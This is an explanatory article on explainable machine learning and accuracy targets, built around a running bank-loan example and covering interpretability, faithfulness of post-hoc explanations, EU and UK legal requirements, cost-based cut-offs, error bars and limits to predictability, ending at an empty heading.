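# Explaining advanced machine-learning models: the present limits, and choosing an algorithm for a required accuracy

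## What it means to explain a learned model

In machine learning, people supply examples and a training procedure, and the procedure finds a rule, called the model. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default supplies its records of past loans. The model is often very accurate but very hard to understand, even for its makers. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give certain outputs, or why some models do so well on new data. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that works on this problem, partly by designing models that people can read and partly by explaining models that they cannot.

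Anyone who has to answer for what a model does has a practical need to explain it. A lender may owe a rejected applicant a reason, and an engineer has to find the cause of a fault. But people use "explanation" to mean several different things, and a model that can be explained in one sense may not be explainable in the others.

### Fitting a model to data

Suppose a bank holds records of 10,000 past loans. Each record gives the age of the borrower's account in years, the borrower's debt as a share of the available credit, the number of late payments, and whether the borrower defaulted. The bank first picks a form for the model, here a weighted sum:

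score = b + w₁ × account age + w₂ × debt ratio + w₃ × late payments

A fixed S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability of default. Statisticians call this logistic regression. The four numbers b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the model's parameters, and nobody at the bank chooses them. Training starts from arbitrary values, makes a forecast for every past loan, and compares the forecasts with what happened using a loss function, a formula that gives a larger penalty to a worse forecast. The usual method, gradient descent, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average penalty, makes those changes and repeats. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how developers then try the trained model on a test set, examples kept out of training. If it does badly, they change the settings and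 train again. *Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, defines accuracy as performance on such unseen data.

Suppose training ends with b = −2 and weights of −0.1, 3 and 0.5. An applicant with a five-year-old account, a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments scores −2 − 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 = −0.3, which the curve turns into a 43% chance of default. Without the late payments, the score would be −1.3 and the chance 21%. A loan officer can do this on paper, see how much the late payments raise the estimate, and object if the figure looks wrong. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models by logistic regression, with these three inputs among others, and cited interpretability as a reason.

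Even a model with four parameters takes some care to interpret. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight describes an association given the other inputs, so it is a mistake to read it as a fact about vaccines.

### Why a list of parameters is not enough

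The bank could choose an even simpler model, a ten-line scorecard. Each line gives points for one fact about the applicant, and a clerk adds them up.

Or it could choose a boosted ensemble of a thousand decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fits each to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. If every tree is four questions deep, each tree has up to 15 questions, four of which apply to any one applicant. A thousand trees have up to 15,000 questions, and a single forecast requires answering 4,000 of them and adding a thousand numbers. Anyone can read one of these trees, but nobody can hold all of them in mind. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules in general, that a person can't work out the decision by thought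 alone when there are enough rules, even if each is simple.

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network with billions of parameters. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units and applies a further function to the result. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then refine it with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the patterns each layer detects come from this training rather than from a programmer, and that the inner workings of such models "remain poorly understood". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn.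 They call the gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it the interpretability gap, and expect that it may widen as models grow.

A learned model can be hard to explain even when all its parameters are public, as they are for some language models. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) acknowledge that a printout of every weight and intermediate value would accurately describe a decision, but say it would be useless for all but trivial problems. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives two reasons. Parameters interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of many others. Networks also often represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond to single parameters, so reading the parameters one at a time does not reveal those properties.

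*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of tape, but nobody could find turbulence or temperature in the data without already having those concepts. Researchers are still looking for the equivalent concepts for neural networks, for instance by tracing circuits, which are connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation.

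### Three things people call an explanation

A rejected loan applicant asks the bank for an explanation. The bank could describe how developers built and trained the system, including which loans are in the records, what years they cover, what form of model the bank chose and what the loss function penalised. Or it could describe the model as a whole, for example how forecast risk rises with the debt ratio across all applicants. The applicant probably wants to know instead why the model forecast a 43% risk for this application.

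The procedure for training a neural network is common knowledge. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first course often have to program the central algorithm themselves, and concludes that nothing about how people train such models is mysterious, though the trained model is opaque. Stein and Raidl would accept that the procedure is known, but they object that following it is different from understanding what happens during training. Researchers with full access to a training run still cannot fully explain how the weights evolve, and they keep running into surprises such as grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has memorised the old. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update builds on the results of earlier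 updates, and the whole path depends on the training data. Without these properties, the network would learn in a fundamentally different way, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

Explaining one output also leaves gaps that an account of the model's training can fill. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that influenced the output would explain that one error. To find out where else the system will make the same mistake, its operators would want to know what in the training data led to it.

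Researchers call an account of one output a *local* explanation and an account of the model's behaviour on all inputs a *global* one. The difference hardly matters for the loan formula, because the same four numbers explain both one output and the model's overall behaviour, but it matters a great deal for a complex model. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected one output, is only a local explanation, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

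### Models that explain themselves, and explanations added later

An *interpretable model*, such as the scorecard, has a structure that a person can follow, so the model is its own explanation. An *opaque model*, or black box, is too large or tangled for a person to follow even with every parameter available. People can still get a *post-hoc explanation* of an opaque model, an account that a separate method produces after training. One well-known method, which Lipton describes, explains a single decision of any model by fitting a small linear model to the original model's behavior near that case and showing the user the linear model's weights.

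Whether to believe such an account depends on its *faithfulness*, or how closely it matches what the model actually computes. Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations fit one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point, but only one matches the process that produced the decision. Someone reading an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is the faithful one. Lipton gives the example of a program that chooses moves in a game and a second model that turns the program's internal state into words. Its makers trained the second model on explanations from human players, so its output sounds like a good player's reasoning but may have little to do with why the program chose a move.

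Some uses don't require a faithful explanation. Sheh and Monteath think that when a household robot puzzles its owner, an explanation the owner will accept may work better than the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour in the situations the owner is likely to see. They rule this out for accident investigation and legal compliance, so a bank that has to show it does not discriminate plainly needs a faithful explanation.

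### Three senses of transparency

The word "transparent" is as loose as "explained", and most later work still starts from the three senses Lipton distinguished.

*Simulatability* is the strictest sense of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The ten-line scorecard meets this standard, but the thousand trees and the language model don't. People can disagree about what counts as reasonable, but only within the limits of human patience and memory. No family of models is inherently interpretable in this sense, because a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

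*Decomposability* requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have a plain meaning of its own. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the example of the generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input. The explainable boosting machine is a modern member of that family. The inputs matter as much as the structure. A loan officer understands "late payments" but not an anonymous column that an analyst has assembled from twelve others. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs of this sort to approach the accuracy of neural networks, so their parts can lose meaning even though their structure is simple.

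*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, but Lipton found no guarantee that training a deep network would work on a new problem. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* later used the term for a person's understanding of how a finished model gets from input to output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it in much the same way. A buyer who sees the term in a supplier's documents should therefore ask which meaning the supplier intends.

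Lipton notes that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency. A loan officer who rejects an applicant explains the decision afterwards in words, and the process that produced the words may differ from the one that produced the decision. This gives some support to post-hoc explanation of models. But Lipton also points out that in university admissions, talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination, so human explanations would be an odd standard for machines.

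### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers discussing opacity most often begin with Humphreys's definition. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, the steps that matter for knowing why it produced its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which perform too many calculations, too quickly, for any person or group to check.

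Zednik applied the definition to machine learning and concluded that opacity is always relative to a person, and that which elements matter depends on the person. The engineer who maintains a loan system needs to know about its internal variables, while the clerk who enters the data needs to know what "income" and "risk" stand for. Zednik also interprets the impossibility in the stronger notion, essential opacity, as a practical one that results from limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better methods can reduce essential opacity, though perhaps never eliminate it.

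Some opacity has nothing to do with the model's complexity. In *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, Burrell separates the opacity that arises from machine-learning algorithms and their scale from two other forms, deliberate secrecy by companies or states and the public's lack of technical training. If a bank keeps a ten-line scorecard secret, it is opaque to every applicant. If the bank publishes it, it may still be opaque to an applicant who has never seen a weighted score. Better explanation methods won't help in either case, because the bank has to disclose the scorecard and then teach applicants how to read it or have someone explain it in ordinary words. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) extends the list to eight sources, some of them social and organisational, and also concludes that the remedy has to fit the source.

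The largest models are opaque for several reasons at once. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) objects that a few private firms now build and study the most capable systems and give outsiders little access to models, data or experiments. Full access would let many more people examine these systems, but they would still need a way to interpret what they saw.

### When the most accurate model is not the explainable one

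Suppose the bank has trained both the four-parameter formula and the thousand trees, and the trees do better on the test set. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) says that organisations usually think they must either deploy the accurate black box and add a post-hoc explainer, or use an interpretable model and accept an "interpretability tax" in accuracy. It argues that this conflict is avoidable and comes from treating prediction and explanation as separate goals.

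Grote and Buchholz also doubt that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, but for a different reason. They know of no proof, and one would be hard to construct while interpretability has no agreed definition. They grant the conflict for the sake of argument and describe two ways to proceed. Sometimes a project can achieve both aims, especially when the data form a table whose columns mean something to people. In other projects, one aim clearly outweighs the other. For example, biologists use AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, to generate hypotheses that they then test by experiment, so they should use the most accurate model even if no one can understand how it works.

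A lender's applicants cannot check a forecast by experiment before they are refused, and a tree-based model may really be more accurate than a simpler one. If so, the lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and whether an explanation added afterwards would be faithful enough for the people who have to rely on it. To decide either, it first needs to know who those people are and what they need explained.

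## Writing down what must be explained, and to whom

A usable explanation requirement states what the bank must explain, to whom, in what depth, and how someone will check the result. The bank can then rule out systems that fail the requirement before it pays for one. Suppose the bank's managers instead write into the specification for their new loan system that "the model must be explainable". A supplier offers the thousand trees with a bar chart of the inputs that mattered most, and believes that this meets the requirement. If the bank's compliance officer disagrees, neither can prove the other wrong, because the requirement contains nothing they can check.

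### Source, depth and scope

Sheh and Monteath proposed three dimensions for writing such requirements in a 2018 paper, which went online again in February 2026. They aimed to match what an application needs with what a machine-learning technique can supply.

*Source* is where the explanatory information comes from. In an *introspective* explanation, the information comes from the process that produced the decision and keeps the meaning it had there. A *post-hoc rationalisation* is a post-hoc explanation made without access to that process. An explanation can also be partly introspective. For example, a method that reads a neural network's intermediate values may use the same representations as the decision process, but it isn't guaranteed to follow the same operations.

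*Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An *attribute* explanation covers how the model used the inputs of the case. A *model* explanation also covers how the training data and any background knowledge produced the model. Sheh and Monteath divide attribute explanations into those that only identify the inputs that mattered and those that show how the model used them, usually by giving some information about where the decision would change. The supplier's bar chart only identifies inputs. An applicant can learn from it that the debt ratio mattered, but not what ratio the bank would have accepted.

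*Scope* roughly follows the split between local and global explanations. *Justification* explains a particular decision or group of decisions, while *teaching* explains the system more generally. Someone who wants to learn about the system might ask which other cases it treats as similar, or what distinguishes one class from another.

The table places three applications from the paper on these dimensions, with some gaps filled in from the definitions.

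| Application | Source | Depth | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service robot that surprises its user | Post-hoc is enough | Attribute, or model if the robot learns as it works | Justification |
| Search for similar products | Post-hoc is enough | Attribute, identifying inputs only | Justification |
| Accident or compliance inquiry | Introspective | Model | Justification or teaching |

A robot that explains a detour with "Because Fred told me to go that way last week" has given a model explanation, because the reason lies in something it learned earlier. For accidents and compliance, Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution with any technique that can't readily provide the explanations required in the table's last row. (Their text swaps "depth" and "scope" here, but the table follows their definitions.) They add that investigators may be the easiest audience to write for, since they have strong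 reasons to work through a difficult explanation.

If the requirement specifies only a type of model, such as a decision tree, the supplier can meet it without giving the applicant an explanation. Suppose borrowers repay whenever their savings exceed the loan. On a graph of savings against loan size, the boundary is a diagonal line. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase of tests. Sheh and Monteath, who use the boundary y = x as their example, consider the resulting rules no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

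### Audience, harm and cost

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, start from the circumstances in which people will use the explanation and turn to the technical tools only afterwards. They ask who will receive the explanation and how much expertise and time that person has, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the system needs explanations to operate, for instance to get safety certification.

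One of their examples is a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The engineers who investigate afterwards need a detailed record of how the car made its decisions. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist. Neither explanation would be useful to the other reader. The purpose of an explanation also matters. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, distinguishes projects that must account for an accident after it happens from projects in which no accident is acceptable, so people need to predict the model's behaviour in advance. A bank has readers with both needs. An applicant wants to know why they were refused, while the staff who approve the model want to know what it will do next year.

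Beaudouin and colleagues would require explanations only where the benefits to society exceed the costs. They count seven kinds of cost: designing the explanation function, losing accuracy, storing records of decisions, exposing trade secrets, conflicting with other aims such as security, committing the organisation to apply the same reason again, and slowing new products. Storing records can also conflict with privacy. For example, an automated passport gate in Europe should generally not keep personal data about the travellers it turns away, so a traveller who later asks why the gate stayed shut may get no answer.

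Their figures for lost accuracy are weaker. Beaudouin and colleagues cite an estimate that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of them. They also report, from a 2018 publication by the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, that banks give explainability as one reason for not adopting better detection systems. Nobody has shown how much more money those systems would have caught. They accept that many costs are hard to quantify and suggest scoring each as low, medium or high, which can help a bank organise an argument but won't settle it.

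### The UK regulator's six types of explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, lists six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*. A *rationale* explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. A *responsibility* explanation identifies who developed and manages the system and whom to ask for a human review. A *data* explanation covers the data behind the decision, and a *fairness* explanation covers the steps taken against bias and whether the person was treated equitably. A *safety and performance* explanation covers accuracy, reliability and security, and an *impact* explanation covers the effects on the individual and on society. Each type can describe either how the organisation builds and runs the system or the outcome in one case.

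Most of the explanations on this list depend little on whether anyone can read the model. The bank can say who reviews complaints, where its training data came from and how often its forecasts are wrong, whether it uses a ten-line scorecard or a thousand trees. The rationale explanation depends most on knowing how the model turned the inputs into an output. A buyer who sorts "explainable" into these types may therefore find that an opaque model can meet most of them, and can concentrate the technical effort on the rest. Even if the bank publishes a readable scorecard, it still has to tell applicants whom to call.

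In *Task 1* of the guidance, the ICO advises organisations to choose the types of explanation before they design or buy a system. It recommends prioritising rationale and responsibility, then adding others according to the sector and the possible harm. For software that filters job applications, the ICO adds fairness, because a model trained on past careers might favour people from all-male schools. For software that helps radiologists find cancer, it adds safety and performance. A system that sorts complaints for a luxury shop needs far less explanation than one that sorts patients in critical care. The advice isn't binding. In *Part 2*, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute describe it as good practice, not a statutory code.

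### What the law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an algorithm makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. But it was unclear what a company must do to comply. In one case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not providing the information. The court responsible for enforcing this decision did not know what the company had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

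The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* adds that describing every step would not be enough either. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

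The ruling seems to require a faithful explanation, one that describes the procedure the company actually applied rather than a plausible alternative. It does not require an interpretable model, but a lender with an opaque model takes a legal risk if it can't establish how the model used the applicant's data.

The EU AI Act adds two duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 protects deployers, the organisations that use a system, by requiring developers to make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The article doesn't specify the type or degree of transparency, so it doesn't require an interpretable model. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as one way to comply.

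Article 13 does not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union), postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses and medical devices among the products covered by Annex I.

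Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), a person seriously affected by a decision can require the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a forecast but made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The article requires only that explanations be "clear and meaningful", while *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that they must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

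The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113*. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027 for Annex III uses, and systems already on the market by then mostly stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably face a dispute over whether the bank's system counts as high-risk.

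In the United States, Regulation B requires banks to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, including whether they relied on a credit score. Beaudouin and colleagues note that this applies whether or not an algorithm made the decision. A bank may use any model for which it can state those reasons truthfully. The regulator can issue or withdraw guidance on complex models without changing the regulation, so a lender should check the current guidance before it writes its refusal letters.

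Rules for governments can be stricter. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a French law that requires agencies to disclose, on request, the parameters they used and the weight of each in the person's case. They think agencies would find it difficult to use neural networks for individual decisions under this law without additional explanation tools. Of the rules discussed here, it comes closest to requiring an interpretable model. In Houston, teachers won a case over algorithmic performance scores because they could not reproduce the scores and check them for errors. That judgment is about access, so a school district could satisfy it by releasing a model that no teacher could understand, as long as the teachers could run it.

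### From a wish to a testable sentence

The bank can now write a better requirement than "the model must be explainable". If it uses the four-parameter formula and refuses anyone with a forecast risk above 30%, it will refuse the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments, whose forecast risk is 43%.

A first draft of the requirement might read, "Every refused applicant gets the main reasons." The bank would fail this if it sent no letter, but "main" is vague. The debt ratio adds 1.2 to this applicant's score and the late payments add 1.0, so one clerk might mention both and another only the debt. With the thousand-tree model, the clerks would first have to agree on how to measure a contribution.

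A better version is: "Each refused applicant gets the reasons that, if changed, would have changed the outcome." A tester can alter the record and run the model again:

| Change to the record | Forecast risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | Refusal |
| One late payment instead of two | 31% | Refusal |
| No late payments | 21% | Approval |
| Debt ratio of 0.21 instead of 0.4 | 29.5% | Approval |
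| One late payment and a debt ratio of 0.38 | 29.7% | Approval |

A letter that gave a single late payment as the reason would fail the test, because the bank would have refused anyway. The table also shows that three different answers pass, which is a weakness in the sentence. Beaudouin and colleagues find such "what if" explanations most helpful when they concern things people can control. The applicant can pay off debt but can't undo a late payment, so the bank should lead with the debt ratio. They add that a question like "What would happen if I were male?" can still help reveal discrimination. That question belongs in the auditor's requirement rather than in this letter.

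The bank might end up with this:

Within 14 days of a refusal, the bank sends the applicant the smallest change to the debt ratio that would have led to approval. If no such change exists, it gives a combined change to the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Each quarter, an auditor picks 500 refusals at random, makes the stated change to each record, and reruns the version of the model that decided the case. The model must approve all 500, and must refuse again if the auditor reverses 0.01 of the change in debt ratio or restores one late payment.

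The last sentence stops the bank from telling every applicant to clear all their debts, which would be true but useless. The bank can always find a change to report, because with no debt and no late payments, any applicant's score would be at most −2, a forecast risk of 12%.

The bank could meet this requirement with either the formula or the thousand trees, because the auditor only has to run the model. The bank could also find the changes stated in the letter by searching from outside the model, which would make the letter what Sheh and Monteath call a post-hoc rationalisation. Even then, the letter's one claim would be exactly true or false of the model, and the auditor could find out which by rerunning it.

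The letter does not list all the data the bank used. The Court of Justice would expect a full list, so the bank needs to add a sentence on that. The letter also describes only one version of the model. An applicant who cuts the debt ratio to 0.21 and returns a year later may meet a retrained model and be refused again. The bank can promise to honour the figure for a fixed period, which is the commitment cost that Beaudouin and colleagues describe, or it can warn the applicant that the figure may change. The bank also has to store the records and old versions of the model for the audit, while privacy law pushes it to delete personal data early. The audit can't show whether applicants understand the letter, so that has to be tested on people.

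### Requirements that nobody can test or meet

Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently transparent" are of some use in a statute because courts can work out their meaning over time. It took a ruling from the EU's highest court to do this in a case about a €10 phone contract. An engineer with a delivery date has no court to interpret such words.

Some requirements sound precise but can't be tested. A bank might demand that a post-hoc explanation match the model's behaviour on every possible application. Sheh and Monteath point out that, in general, the only way to find where such an explanation departs from the model is to try inputs, and no one can try them all. The bank could instead require a match on, say, 98% of 10,000 past applications. That can be tested, though the result is little evidence of how well the explanation matches the model for applicants unlike those in the past.

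The opposite mistake is to write, "The supplier must explain completely how the model reaches each output." A supplier could meet the literal wording with a useless printout of every weight. If the bank adds that a person must be able to understand the explanation, no supplier of a large language model can comply, for both mathematical and practical reasons. Safety engineers have a related difficulty because they traditionally check software against a document that fully describes its intended behaviour. Beaudouin and colleagues report that writing such a document is considered the hardest part of certifying a neural network.

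The bank usually makes more progress by asking a narrower question. Suppose it wants a language model to summarise application files for its loan officers. It could require every statement in a summary to cite the page of the file that supports it, so that the loan officer can check the summary against the file. It could also require a reviewer to confirm at least 98% of the citations in 200 summaries. The citations would not explain why the network left out a letter from the applicant's employer. If the bank must also explain such omissions, it may have to give the job to a different kind of system or to a person.

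## Setting the accuracy target

The bank also has to decide how accurate its loan model must be. An accuracy target consists of a metric, a threshold and the data on which the bank will measure the model. A common shortcut is to train several models and write the best score, say 91%, into the specification. That score only measures how one model performed on one set of records, and the bank's lending business may need much lower or higher accuracy.

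### What the measures count

Suppose the bank tests a model on 1,000 past loans, 100 of which ended in default. If the bank had refused everyone with a forecast risk above 25%, it would have refused 150 people. Of these, 60 defaulted and 90 repaid, so the model raised 90 false alarms and missed 40 defaults.

*Accuracy* is the share of cases the model gets right, here (60 + 810)/1,000 = 87%. A bank that approved everyone would be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid. The *false positive rate* is the share of good borrowers the model flags, 90/900 = 10%. The *false negative rate* is the share of defaulters it misses, 40/100 = 40%.

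Both rates change with the cut-off. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) measures how well the model ranks people, whatever the cut-off. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one. Suppose two people who defaulted had forecasts of 43% and 21%, and three who repaid had forecasts of 30%, 12% and 5%. There are six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, and the defaulter has the higher forecast in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ranking people at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

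*Calibration* means that forecasts match frequencies. If 200 applicants each have a forecast default risk of 20%, about 40 should default. Halving every forecast would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. A model that gives everyone the average risk is well calibrated but can't tell one applicant from another, as *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes.

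The *root mean squared error* is a common measure for forecasts of an amount, such as the money recovered after a default. If four forecasts are wrong by €100, €100, €300 and €500, the squared errors average 90,000, and the square root is €300. This is higher than the plain average of €250 because squaring gives the large errors more weight.

### From the costs of error to a cut-off

Suppose a missed default costs the bank ten times as much as refusing a good customer. Call the cost of a false alarm 1 and the cost of a missed default 10. For an applicant whose probability of default is p, refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and approving has an expected cost of p × 10. Refusing is cheaper when

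1 − p < 10p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%.

In general, the cut-off is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any reasonable set of costs. Many programs use 50% unless someone changes it, which is right only if both errors cost the same. The 30% cut-off in the bank's refusal letters implies that a missed default costs 2.3 times as much as a false alarm, whether or not the bank intended that.

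On the 1,000 test loans, the results might look like this:

| Rule | Defaults missed | Good customers refused | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Refuse above 25% | 40 | 90 | 87% | 490 |
| Refuse above 1/11 | 15 | 250 | 73.5% | 400 |

The least accurate rule is the cheapest, so a bank with these costs should set a target for cost rather than accuracy. The rule depends on calibrated forecasts, where a forecast of 9% means a 9% risk.

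The costs may also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2%, and stopping a fraud is worth $20. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 4%. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 5, the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default exceeds 1/6. A bank that counts the 1 as a gain when it approves a good customer and again as a loss when it refuses one would set the cut-off at 2/7, and would approve loans that lose money on average.

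Changing the cut-off can also make an explanation requirement impossible to meet. Under the four-parameter formula, an applicant with no debt and no late payments still has a forecast risk above 1/11 until the account is about three years old. The bank had promised to tell each refused applicant what change to debt or late payments would have led to approval. No such change exists for these applicants, so the bank has to revise the letter, the formula or the cut-off.

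### How precise a test score is

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error, which is √(s(1 − s)/n) when a model gets a share s of n independent cases right. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s. For a score of 90% on 2,000 cases, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points and the interval runs from 88.7% to 91.3%.

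Suppose a second supplier tests its model on a different 2,000 cases and reports 89%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 0.97 points. The difference is 1 point, give or take 1.9, so the second model may be no worse.

The bank can learn more by running both models on the same 2,000 cases. On most cases, both models will be right or both will be wrong, and these cases don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose both are right on 1,760 cases and both wrong on 180, while the first model alone is right on 40 and the second alone on 20. The scores are still 90% and 89%, but the models differ on only 60 cases, and the margin of error on the difference shrinks to about 0.8 points. The first model is probably better, though perhaps by only a quarter of a point.

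People who publish such comparisons often skip this step. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

A test can be less precise than its size suggests if its cases are related or the outcome that matters is rare. Cases are related when, for example, one borrower has several loans. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The bank's false negative rate of 40% is based on only 100 defaulters, so its margin of error is almost 10 points either way, however many good borrowers are in the test set.

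### Ceilings that no algorithm can raise

If 30% of a group of loan applicants with identical records will default, the best any model can do is predict that all of them will repay, and it will be wrong about 30% of them. If this group is half of all applicants and the other half have a 10% risk of default, the lowest possible overall error rate is 20%, so no algorithm can exceed 80% accuracy on these records. Statisticians call this rate the Bayes error. For two outcomes, it is the average over all cases of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, where p is the probability of one outcome given the record.

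Wrong labels lower the maximum measured accuracy in the same way. If clerks recorded a random 5% of outcomes wrongly, a model that predicted every actual outcome correctly would score about 95%.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running American survey to investigate what information prediction models were missing. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from data collected up to age 9. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy the paper calls Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he had moved his online schooling to the basement, where he often played video games, and nobody could have recorded this at age 9.

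More computing does not remove such errors. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes in the same survey. The models predicted few outcomes well, and even for the most predictable ones, this procedure typically did little better than a very simple one.

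Dutch data on births give an idea of how much chance limits accuracy. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. Entries were scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the births and most of the births it predicts happen. The best survey-based model reached 0.76. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that the highest achievable F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94. The gap could come from poor data, poor methods or chance that the simulation left out. On the much larger population registers, an ensemble of decision trees scored 0.59, while a fine-tuned language model and another large neural network each scored 0.57.

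A ceiling on accuracy applies only to the information available. Yan and Rahal (2024) stress in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome hard to predict from one set of inputs may be easy to predict from another. A bank that needs more accuracy than its records allow should therefore look for better records before trying a more complex algorithm.

Estimates of the ceiling are also uncertain. Ushio and colleagues found that an existing model's error on a set of images was below the estimated minimum, because the estimate was based on disagreements among people who had seen shrunken copies of the images. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation Based on Instance-Level* (2026), the choice of estimator determined whether a model that labels emotions appeared to have reached its ceiling.

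### When the hospital or the year changes

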